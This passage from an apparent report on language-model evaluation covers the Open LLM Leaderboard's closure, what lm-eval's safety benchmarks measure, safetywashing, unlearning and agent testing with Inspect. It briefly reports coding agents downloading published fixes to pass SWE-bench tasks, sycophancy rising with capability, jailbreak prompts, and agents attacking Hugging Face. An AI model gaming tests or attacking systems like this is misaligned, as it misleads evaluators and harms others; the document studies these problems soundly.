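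This is one well-placed observer's impression, and he offers no survey to back it. One reader replied that in their experience more people used leaderboards badly than well. The defence is also mainly about people choosing a model, while the more serious complaint is about people training one. A ranking can help a small company find five promising models and still lead a hundred developers to work on the wrong thing. Lambert himself had written earlier that the leaderboard and Chatbot Arena were "extremely limited" and could not support a company's final decision. Fourrier similarly told users to pick three or four models that met their needs and try them on their own task.

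The public outputs are a stronger part of the defence, because they led to corrections. Users and outside teams used them to find faults such as the one in DROP. A user had raised the low maths scores of Qwen models well before Hugging Face replaced the answer checker. According to a reply to MaziyarPanahi in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, Meta's staff helped find another fault in how the leaderboard read MATH answers. MaziyarPanahi had noticed that a model's score in the ranking differed from its score in the published details, apparently because Hugging Face had updated only one of them.

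But the corrections were slow. Hugging Face spent about a month checking the version 2 tests before launch, yet the maths scores remained badly wrong for another eight months. Hugging Face noticed the problem because Qwen's scores were much lower than those its developers had published. In that case, the developers' own figures were a better guide than the independent ranking meant to check them. Independent evaluation helps prevent developers from choosing prompts that flatter their models, but a faulty answer checker will still treat some models unfairly.

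### Closure in 2025

In 2024 Fourrier expected that version 2 would also become too easy and that Hugging Face would then make a version 3. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard instead. On 14 March 2025, a month after the maths correction, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". At about that time Oumi, a company that makes training software, still described the version 2 tests in its *Leaderboards* documentation as the most popular standard benchmarks in research and industry.

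The announcement presents many specialized leaderboards, each with its own maintainers, as more sustainable than one company testing every model. It gives no technical reason, but practical pressures probably contributed. The cluster had been full in January, models with hundreds of billions of parameters were becoming common, and the tests would soon have needed replacing again. Fourrier now lists the leaderboard among her team's past projects, and the team still maintains Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation library. The old results are still public in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* and its version 2 counterpart.

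As alternatives, burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena, RewardBench for models that score answers during training, GAIA for agents, and a leaderboard for models that handle images. One user, who said their own model had been the best of those based on Mistral-7B, replied angrily that these sites mostly ranked big providers' models and that people who trained their own had nowhere left to compare them. The complaint is hard to dismiss, because a hobbyist can use Chatbot Arena to choose a model to download but not to check whether their own fine-tuning worked. They can still run the harness, but they have to pay for the computing and will find it harder to convince anyone of the result.

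### Scores stored with the models

Hugging Face introduced a different system in February 2026. It now collects scores that other people report instead of running the tests itself. Its *Community Evals* (2026) says that papers, model pages and evaluation sites still report conflicting scores for the same model, much the same problem that led to the first leaderboard.

The maintainers of a benchmark add a file to its dataset that specifies how to run the test. A model's scores are stored in files beside its weights, and Hugging Face collects them into a ranking on the benchmark's page. Anyone can propose a score for any model and link to a paper or a log as evidence. The score appears with a "community" label even if the developer hasn't approved it, and a separate badge marks results that Hugging Face considers verified. The company planned to start with four benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro, GPQA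 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, were ready at launch.

The files that specify a test use a format based on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, rather than on lm-eval's task files. EleutherAI's program produced every score on the old leaderboard, but it does not have that role in the new system.

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes the submissions as transparent, versioned and reproducible. They are transparent and versioned because the site keeps a history of who added or changed a score, but their reproducibility depends on the people who submit results. The old leaderboard used the same software and hardware for everyone, while two scores in Community Evals may come from different engines or providers even when both testers followed the same specification.

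Developers and benchmark maintainers also have some control over which scores readers see. Developers can close a proposed score and hide results for their models. Maintainers can remove a model from their ranking if they dispute its score, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Maintainers need that power to deal with false claims. Letting developers hide results is harder to justify, because the scores they most want to hide are often the ones users need.

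Hugging Face concedes that the system won't stop developers from training on test questions or make benchmarks better predictors of real use. It aims only to show who tested what, when and how. In the same month, the EvalEval Coalition, a multi-institution group, launched a related project, Every Eval Ever, which accepts results from both developers and outside evaluators. Both projects depend on someone having already run the tests. Someone usually tests a large developer's new model, but unknown developers have lost the free evaluation that once gave them a chance to be noticed.

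## What the harness's safety tests measure

TruthfulQA was the only score on version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard that readers could take as a measure of safety. The harness contains several more tests that people use for this purpose, covering misconceptions, hazardous knowledge, social bias, hate speech and moral judgment. Nearly all of them run the same way as ARC and MMLU.

### The safety tasks

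| Task | Subject | What the harness compares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | The probabilities of true and false answers | Higher is better |
| WMDP | Knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers | The letters A to D | Lower is safer |
| BBQ | Stereotypes in questions about people | Answers that name one person, name another, or say that the text doesn't tell | Accuracy, plus a measure of bias |
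| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes common in the United States | Two nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped | Share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable; 50% is ideal |
| ToxiGen | Hateful statements about minority groups | "Yes" and "No", as answers to whether a statement is hateful | Higher is better |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgments | Labels for a described situation, such as whether an action is wrong | Higher is better |

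None of these tasks tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. ToxiGen comes closest in subject, but in the harness it tests whether a model labels hate speech correctly. A model can label every statement correctly and still write hateful text when a user asks for it. HELM's toxicity metric instead scores the text the model writes.

A high score on ETHICS also has a limited meaning: it shows only that the model's verdicts on short scenarios agree with the dataset's labels. *LM Harness Evaluation Type*, a page in the documentation for NVIDIA's evaluation software, groups ETHICS with TruthfulQA as measures of "model truthfulness and ethical reasoning". "Reasoning" fairly describes what ETHICS tests, but a hurried reader could take the score as evidence of how the model will behave.

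A model with two opposite biases can get the ideal score of 50% on CrowS-Pairs. This happens if, for example, it always prefers the stereotype for one group and always prefers the alternative for another group with the same number of sentence pairs.

### How TruthfulQA works

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. A model trained to imitate web text may also learn the errors in it, and a larger model may copy them more closely. The first results fitted this idea. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

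In the original test, models wrote their answers and people judged them. The paper reports that a version of GPT-3 trained to predict those judgments was 90–96% accurate on answers from models it had not seen. Most users of the harness run the multiple-choice versions, which are cheaper because they need no judge.

In the version called MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the model passes if the true answer has the highest log-likelihood. MC2 allows several true answers and gives partial credit:

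MC2 = Σ P(true answers) / (Σ P(true answers) + Σ P(false answers))

Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.3% and 0.1%, and two false answers 0.4% and 0.2%. It fails MC1 because the most probable answer is false, and it scores 40% on MC2. Hugging Face used MC2 for the leaderboard.

The harness puts a few ordinary questions and answers before each test question. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety benchmarks led by the Center for AI Safety, reports that these examples avoid misleading questions. They show the model the format without warning it about trick questions.

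### Passing without the question

Alex Turner reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (writing as TurnTrout, January 2025) that a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. Turner and Mark Kurzeja had been looking for flaws in popular datasets during a project at Google DeepMind.

The procedure uses two tricks. The first relies on the rule that only one option is correct. If one option says that a miracle can turn water into wine and another says that water can be turned into wine, the first can't be true unless the second is too, so the first must be wrong. The second trick is to pick the odd one out. TruthfulQA's false answers often restate the same misconception in different words, so the true answer stands out.

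Turner examined 256 of the MC1 questions by hand and found only 37 on which neither trick worked.

| Method | Accuracy on MC1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Ruling out options that imply others, then guessing | 57.1% |
| GPT-4, at its release | 60% |
| Picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Both tricks, as Turner's program applied them | 66.6% |
| Both tricks, in theory | 79.6% |

Turner's program showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the answer options without the question and asked which options implied others and which looked odd. The 66.6% was therefore measured, while the 79.6% assumes that someone applies both tricks perfectly. Turner later said that the higher figure might be slightly too high because of a labelling error. Kurzeja found an even simpler flaw in HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognize made-up answers. On its question-answering part, a rule based only on the answer's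 length was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5.

TruthfulQA's creators replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They had written many of the answers as paraphrases to help judges recognize differently worded responses, and these later became the multiple-choice options. They released a new version with one true and one false answer per question, matched where possible in length and format, and recommended it for future work.

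They also argued that past results were probably valid. If models had been using the extra options as clues, capable models should have scored higher with more options, but nearly all scored higher with two. Guessing is also easier with two options, however, which weakens this evidence. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 69% on MC1. If clues doubled its success at guessing on MC1, from 22% to 45%, it would still score only 78%. The result therefore makes heavy use of the clues unlikely but doesn't rule out moderate use.

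Both tricks require a model to compare the options, which it can't do in the harness's MC1 and MC2 tasks because their cloze format hides them. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* describes the cloze format as the original procedure and says that showing all the options at once became common later. The scores on Hugging Face's leaderboard therefore can't have come from eliminating options, but Turner's results are a good reason to distrust TruthfulQA scores from tests that show the options.

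Clues within a single answer can still affect the harness's scores. An audit from the University of Utah, *judging by the cover*, found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A model that has learned to contradict the user will give answers with these openings a higher probability, whether or not it has learned the facts. True answers are also a little longer and more hedged, but their length counts against them in MC1, which uses raw log-likelihoods and so favours short answers. The score alone doesn't show how these effects balance for a given model.

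### The leaderboard's only safety number

When the leaderboard had four tests, TruthfulQA made up a quarter of the average, so a 10-point gain on it raised a model's average by 2.5 points. Developers could easily get those points by training on the instruction-tuning datasets that contained TruthfulQA questions.

The ranking measured nothing else that people usually mean by safety. If a developer had trained a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, its rank would have fallen only if the training also lowered its scores on science, maths or misconceptions. A small company that chose a model for a public chatbot from the top of the list would have learned nothing about how it responded to abusive users.

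Version 2 dropped TruthfulQA and included no safety tests. This was an improvement in one respect, because readers could no longer mistake a test of misconceptions for a test of safety. But it also meant that thousands of developers were competing on a ranking that did not measure safety.

### WMDP and the attempt to remove knowledge

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are meant to cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough to publish. The benchmark became public in March 2024, and the project cost more than $200,000.

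Researchers use WMDP mainly to test unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a trained model. The biology part comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the sensitive topics and 66,360 on general biology. A typical method trains the model to process the first set badly and the second set normally. If WMDP accuracy falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy stays the same, the method appears to have worked.

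The two scores alone don't establish that conclusion. A model that can't match answers to letters also scores about 25%, as GPT-NeoX-20B does on MMLU, so losing that ability can look like losing knowledge. The model may also still have the knowledge in a form that the test doesn't detect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo the effects of existing methods.

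### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only which documents were included. One filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, about 8% of the main training set. A weaker version used the same list for most of training, but in the last stage a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents and kept the harmless ones. The most thorough version of this pipeline added less than 1% to the computation required.

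The ordinary biology questions could not measure the result, because the right answer can often be picked without reading the question. Always choosing the longest answer is correct 46% of the time, and three other models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%.

The researchers therefore made two new versions of the test. For the robust version, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. For the cloze version, they removed 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, and scored each remaining answer by its length-normalized log-likelihood. The table gives accuracy in percent.

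| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed questions | Robust (868) | Cloze (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

On the original test, the strongly filtered model scores 15 points above chance and seems to have kept a good deal of the knowledge. It scores 10 points above chance on the robust version and at chance on the cloze version. At this sample size, the 95% margins are about 3 points, so the two filters are statistically indistinguishable on the robust questions.

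Filtering out biology papers lowered accuracy on the removed questions by 17 to 24 points, so those questions depended on more than test-taking tricks. Some answer options are true statements on their own, and biology knowledge is enough to pick them out without the question. The robust version therefore leaves out some real knowledge along with the shortcuts. The cloze version avoids this problem, but its range is narrow, because even the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance.

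O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the vocabulary list flagged. Both gained about 2 points on the robust version. The gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

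The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the sensitive papers. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Circuit breaking, one of those earlier methods, scrambles a model's internal processing of the unwanted topic. It did about as well as filtering on the first tests, and slightly better on multiple choice. But it quickly stopped working under further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models. Two models with the same low WMDP score can therefore differ greatly in how well that score survives further training.

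Another experiment revealed a problem with the test itself. The researchers had a model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the training data, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further. WMDP scores often rose instead. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions, which would raise its score without giving it any new correct knowledge.

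The study acknowledges several limits. The models are small and much weaker than other open models of the same size, and the team trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original questions. A filtered model also answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering would offer little protection if the model could search the web. WMDP measures what a model remembers, and carrying out a dangerous project takes much more than recall.

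### When safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. If a bigger model automatically scores higher on a "safety" test, a company can train a bigger model and announce progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

One study ran 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and on dozens of safety benchmarks. It used the harness for most of these runs. It left out closed models partly because log-probabilities are hard to get from them.

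The analysis has three steps:

1. They rescale each capability benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models.
2. They use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this sum is its capability score. This one number accounts for 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models.
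3. They rank the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the Spearman correlation, when there are no ties, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher number always means safer. A rank correlation equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.68 with each other among the chat models.

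| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't give the answer | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| ToxiGen | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| CrowS-Pairs, English | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | −0.91 | −0.89 |

By this measure, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are as closely tied to general ability as ordinary capability tests are. The two halves of BBQ give very different results. In one half, the text says who did something, so the questions mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included them for contrast with the ambiguous questions in the other half. Ren and colleagues complain that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, have nevertheless reported scores on the unambiguous questions as a safety result.

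WMDP's safety score has the strongest correlation with general capability of all the tests, but the correlation is negative, because more capable models answer more questions correctly, including those on hazardous subjects. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP isn't prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the score by making a model more capable. Reducing a model's general ability can improve the score, so unlearning papers have to report that ability alongside it.

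The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, while the 0.81 for TruthfulQA is compatible with roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Eight of the chat models belong to one family, Qwen 1.5, so the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests. For CrowS-Pairs and the ambiguous half of BBQ, the correlation changes sign between base and chat models.

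A test's format can matter as much as its subject. Ren and colleagues also had chat models write answers to TruthfulQA's questions, and used GPT-4o to judge them. The correlation between capability and truthfulness was 0.33, compared with 0.81 for MC1. A written answer can count as truthful if the model declines to comment. When the score also required the answer to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. Models can't decline to answer in the multiple-choice test, so its scores can't distinguish a cautious model from an ignorant one.

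Tests of behaviour showed a different pattern. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's stated opinion, was worse in more capable chat models, with a correlation of −0.67. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to track capability while tests of behaviour often don't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it.

### What a correlation leaves open

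The benchmark's creators answered this critique too, in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They argue that a good score takes both knowledge and a disposition to be truthful. If every company trains its chat models to be truthful, the remaining differences between models will come mostly from knowledge, and scores will correlate highly with capability. That would not make the test useless, because companies may have used it, or similar questions, while developing that training. They also report that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that the training does affect truthfulness.

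This reply identifies a real limit of the method, because a correlation across finished models doesn't show what happens when someone changes one model. Suppose ten companies each apply a technique that adds 15 points to their model's TruthfulQA score. Every model improves, but the ranking and its correlation with capability stay the same.

Ren and colleagues accept this for some measures. The Brier score, which the harness also computes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models on MMLU, so it is a poor way to compare how well models judge their own uncertainty. They say it can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model. But they worry that once a score becomes popular, people usually use it to compare models regardless of its creators' advice, as happened with BBQ.

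Together, the critique and the reply support using TruthfulQA to compare versions of the same model, provided the questions haven't leaked into the training data. They give little support for using it to rank different models by safety, as the leaderboard did.

### An improbable answer is not a refusal

The harness can measure the probability a model assigns to any text, including a harmful answer. For several reasons, a low probability in such a safety test does not mean that the model won't produce the answer.

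A log-likelihood is computed for one exact string, but a harmful answer can be worded in thousands of ways. Suppose model A complies with a dangerous request 90% of the time and spreads its answers evenly over 10,000 wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.009%, or a log-likelihood of about −9.3. Model B complies 10% of the time but always uses the same wording, which therefore has a log-likelihood of about −2.3. If the test uses B's wording, which is also one of A's, A looks far safer even though it complies nine times as often.

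Log-likelihood scoring also doesn't let the model generate its own opening words, where refusals usually start. The harness supplies the harmful answer and computes the probability of each token given the ones before it. Once the opening words are in place, the rest may be quite predictable, so a length-normalized score can be high for a model that would never have started the answer. The total log-likelihood can be low for a model that would have started differently but given the same information.

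Multiple-choice tests have no option for refusing. On WMDP, the harness compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the four answer letters, however small they are. A chat model that would respond "I can't help with that" still assigns some probability to each letter, and the most probable letter may well be the right one. The test then correctly records that the model has the knowledge, but does not measure whether it would refuse. A low score likewise suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, not that it would refuse to answer.

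The prompt may also lack the format in which the model learned to refuse. Developers train refusals mostly on conversations, and a bare question followed by "Answer:" doesn't look like one. The harness can apply a chat template, but the user has to turn it on.

Measuring refusal requires the model to write a response and a person or program to judge it. Ren and colleagues did this with HarmBench, a set of 410 harmful behaviours, and counted how often attempts to elicit them failed. Among chat models, the correlation between this failure rate and capability was −0.18 for plain requests and −0.31 for requests that came with prompts people had written to get around refusals. A model's rank on MMLU, TruthfulQA or WMDP would have predicted these results poorly.

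### Checking what a safety method costs

The harness has been more useful to safety research as a way to check for side effects. Any method that removes knowledge from a model or changes its behaviour may also damage its other abilities, so researchers can run the same benchmarks before and after the change. Because the questions, prompts and scoring stay the same, most of the biases that distort comparisons between different models cancel out.

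O'Brien and colleagues used the harness in this way, with its default settings unless they stated otherwise. They ran the usual benchmarks and also split MMLU into 53 subjects unrelated to the filter and a group for high-school and college biology. This distinguishes general damage from the loss of harmless biology knowledge that a user would want to keep. The table gives their main models' accuracies in percent, including those for MMLU as a whole.

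| Training data | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. The study concludes that filtering did no apparent harm to unrelated abilities, which is reasonable for the weak filter. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, though some of that drop may come from the biology subjects.

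The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA. Without that test, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the weakly filtered one 59.2%. Another table in the paper gives LAMBADA scores of 51.9% for what appears to be the same unfiltered model and 54.1% for the filtered one, a gain of about 2 points instead of 7. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The team released the models and the evaluation code, so anyone can investigate by rerunning the test, which takes little compute for models of this size.

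Circuit breaking also had only minor effects on these benchmarks. If the team had measured only WMDP and general ability, filtering and circuit breaking would have looked about equally good, despite the large difference in their durability. The harness can show that a method reduces general ability too much, but a method that passes still needs to be tested for whether it withstands attempts to defeat it.

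Steering has a similar need for cheap checks. A researcher finds a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to some behaviour, often by comparing activations on contrasting examples, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength of the steering. A small α may do nothing, and a large one can make the model incoherent. EleutherAI added support for steered models in 2025, so a researcher can run MMLU or GSM8K at several values of α and see where general ability starts to fall. Before that, each team had to write its own code to connect a steered model to the benchmarks. According to EleutherAI (2026), a contributor tidied up the feature's naming in the May 2026 release, which suggests that it is still in use.

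These checks detect only the changes that the benchmarks measure. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much training data may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. A steered model could also keep its MMLU score but start refusing harmless requests, and a multiple-choice test that gives it no way to refuse would not detect the change.

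## Whether safety testing of frontier models needs different tools

In the harness's safety tasks, a model answers one question at a time and never sees the result of anything it does. Many of the risks that worry government safety institutes, such as a model breaking into a computer network, arise only when the model acts over many steps, so a program built around single text requests can't test for them directly.

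The answer to a lettered MMLU question is one token long, but some safety tests require far more. The UK AI Security Institute has a cyber task called "The Last Ones", which takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model in the institute's tests solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

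Small differences in accuracy per step can add up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 99%. They score one point apart on a single-step test, but on a 40-step task where any mistake causes failure, the first succeeds 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰) and the second 67%. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the formula exaggerates the gap, but a single-step test doesn't measure the ability to recover either.

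The claim is weaker for knowledge and refusals, which can show up in a single response. In October 2026 Scale AI and a US government testing centre released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dual-use. Safety institutes also use ordinary benchmarks. UK AISI lists general capability tests as one way to spot a model that needs closer examination. In a joint pilot described by NIST, the US standards institute, three governments' institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K and two other benchmarks to find out how their methods differed.

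### What an agent test needs

| Part | Why an agent test needs it | What lm-eval has |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent runs commands that could damage the tester's machine or reach other computers | No sandbox for an agent, though a custom scorer can run code that the model has finished writing |
| Tools | The agent has to read files, run programs or search | No tool calls among its three kinds of request |
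| State over many turns | Each step depends on the results of earlier ones | Prompts can contain earlier turns, but the model responds once |
| Grader | Success may be a changed file or database instead of a sentence | Exact match, custom code or a second model, applied to the response |
| Transcript | Testers need to see how the agent got its result | A saved prompt and response for each question |

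A user could write a back end that runs an agent and gives the harness only the agent's final text. The harness would then score that text without any record of the agent's steps, and the user would have to build the sandbox and tools separately.

A sandbox protects the validity of the score as well as the tester's computer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bugs in open-source software. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except calls to the model.

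Graders need similar care. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide to agent tests, describes tasks in which an agent has to fit curves to the peaks in graphene measurements and report a ratio that indicates defects. A script that skipped the fitting and only read off the peaks' heights got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds a check on each fitted peak.

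They also ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which failed 13 times. In 11 of those failures the model produced no results file, and in the other two it fitted the curves wrongly. Both kinds of failure got the same score, so telling them apart required reading the transcripts. A developer who saw only the score might have tried to improve the model's curve fitting, when the usual problem was the missing file.

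Reading transcripts at this scale is itself difficult. In October 2026, UK AISI released *Transect*, a program that turns a long agent transcript into an interactive report with links to the passages behind each judgment. Language models do some of the sorting, and the institute warns that they can be wrong. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, describes the same difficulty after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators used other agents to search the records for harmful actions and acknowledged that this could introduce biases.

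An agent test also needs a limit on how long the agent may work, and this limit affects the score. On two sets of software tasks, UK AISI found that success rates rose by about 25% when it raised the limit from one million tokens to ten million. The number of tokens an agent needs grows steeply with the time a human expert would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed limit therefore rules out the hardest tasks first. A failure may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens, so a low score is poor evidence that a model is safe.

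### Closed models and missing probabilities

Frontier companies often withhold the probabilities that log-likelihood scoring needs. An API that returns them only for the tokens the model wrote and a few likely alternatives may be enough to compare the answer letters A to D, but it gives no score for a full answer that the model didn't write.

In the forms described earlier, all six of the harness's safety tasks compare probabilities, so they can't run on a model whose probabilities are unavailable. Testers can instead ask the model to answer with a letter, or let it answer freely and have a judge grade the reply. But both change the test, because the model can refuse, hedge or ignore the required format. A table that puts a closed model's written answers beside an open model's log-likelihoods is therefore comparing results from two different procedures.

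Companies could give trusted evaluators access to token probabilities, which would let them run the old multiple-choice tests and measure calibration again. This would help less with reasoning models, because the probability of "B" immediately after the question describes an answer given without reasoning, whereas users get answers produced after reasoning. The probability of one fixed text also can't show what an agent would do after 50 tool calls, since each result changes what the agent sees next.

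Inspect avoids the problem in its ordinary tests by scoring what the model writes or does, which any API can return.

### How Inspect works

UK AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. A test in Inspect, also called a task, combines these parts:

- **Dataset:** the questions or assignments, each with its correct answer or some other target for the scorer.
- **Solver:** the procedure that produces a result. It can be a single call to the model, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or an agent that calls tools in a loop.
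- **Scorer:** the code that judges the result, by matching text, asking another model or inspecting files.
- **Sandbox:** an optional isolated environment, often a container, in which the agent's commands run.

Inspect records the conversation and passes the record from one solver to the next. When the model calls a tool, Inspect runs the tool, adds its output to the record and calls the model again. The scorer receives the record at the end and can also run checks in the sandbox, such as whether a program now passes its tests. Inspect logs the messages and tool calls.

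The plant question from earlier looks like this in Inspect, with the import lines left out:

```python
@task
def plant_quiz():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="Which part of a plant turns sunlight into sugar?",
            choices=["roots", "chloroplasts", "the bark of the stem",
                     "the tubes that carry its water"],
            target="B",
        )],
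        solver=multiple_choice(),
        scorer=choice(),
    )
```

The multiple_choice solver lists the options with letters and prompts the model to reply in a fixed form, such as "ANSWER: B". The choice scorer then compares the letter in the reply with the target.

| | lm-eval, lettered format | Inspect, default multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | A configuration file | A Python function |
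| What the model returns | Log-probabilities of four letters | Written text |
| How the program finds the answer | Takes the most probable letter | Reads the letter in the reply |
| If the model would refuse | It still gets a letter, which may be right | It gets no point, and the refusal is in the log |
| Closed models | Need an API that returns the probabilities | Need only an API that returns text |

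A model that gives the right letter the highest probability but doesn't write it can pass in lm-eval and fail in Inspect, as it could fail in HELM. For a chat model that follows instructions, lm-eval and Inspect should usually agree.

Users can make the two tests nearly identical, because lm-eval can also score answer letters that the model writes. The programs differ more when a tester wants to evaluate more than one response. In Inspect, the tester can replace the solver with an agent, give it tools and a sandbox, and keep the same dataset and often the same scorer. lm-eval has no equivalent step between the prompt and the score.

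### Who uses Inspect

UK AISI reports in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that it uses Inspect for many of its own frontier evaluations and that other government institutions have adopted Inspect. METR, a research institute that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, has built its cloud evaluation platform on Inspect.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had already run tens of thousands of test samples with its own framework. It switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains that it is better to build secure sandboxes once than for every group to build its own, and that converting Apollo's tests for partners who used other software had been "quite painful". Apollo hoped that Inspect would become the default way to share evaluations. lm-eval spread among developers of open models for much the same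 reasons.

A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* lists one that attacks agents to make them leak data and another that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie, along with ordinary knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. According to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, the collection's users include UK AISI, METR and the US government's testing centre. Some run a familiar benchmark to check that they have connected a new model properly before starting a more expensive test, or to interpret an odd result during one.

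The maintainers of Inspect Evals face some of the same problems as EleutherAI. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports that incomplete documentation makes published results hard to reproduce, and that judging a new test's quality can take specialist knowledge. EleutherAI accepts tasks from anyone, but Inspect Evals has become more restrictive. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains the collection, takes code only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Others can list a test they host themselves, or report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. The restriction should catch more errors before release, but it also makes the collection depend on a small group's time.

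In June 2026 UK AISI published a guide to the parts of its testing set-up that Inspect doesn't cover, including how it contains risky tests, tracks calls to companies' models and hosts large open models. UK AISI says that every team that attempts serious evaluation has had to build much of this from scratch. An independent researcher can run lm-eval on a small model with one graphics card, but a similar test of a frontier agent takes far more work and money. Chen and colleagues report that some agents cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on ExploitBench alone.

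### One format for results from different programs

The evaluation tools lm-eval, HELM and Inspect save results in incompatible files. In September 2026, Ghosh's *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (2026) announced joint work by UK AISI and the EvalEval Coalition on the broader problem of reproducibility. The coalition's existing project for recording results, Every Eval Ever, is a shared file format and public database.

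Each record is a JSON file, a common format for structured text. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes four blocks of information:

- who produced the result, and how
- which model they tested, and whether they ran it themselves or used an API
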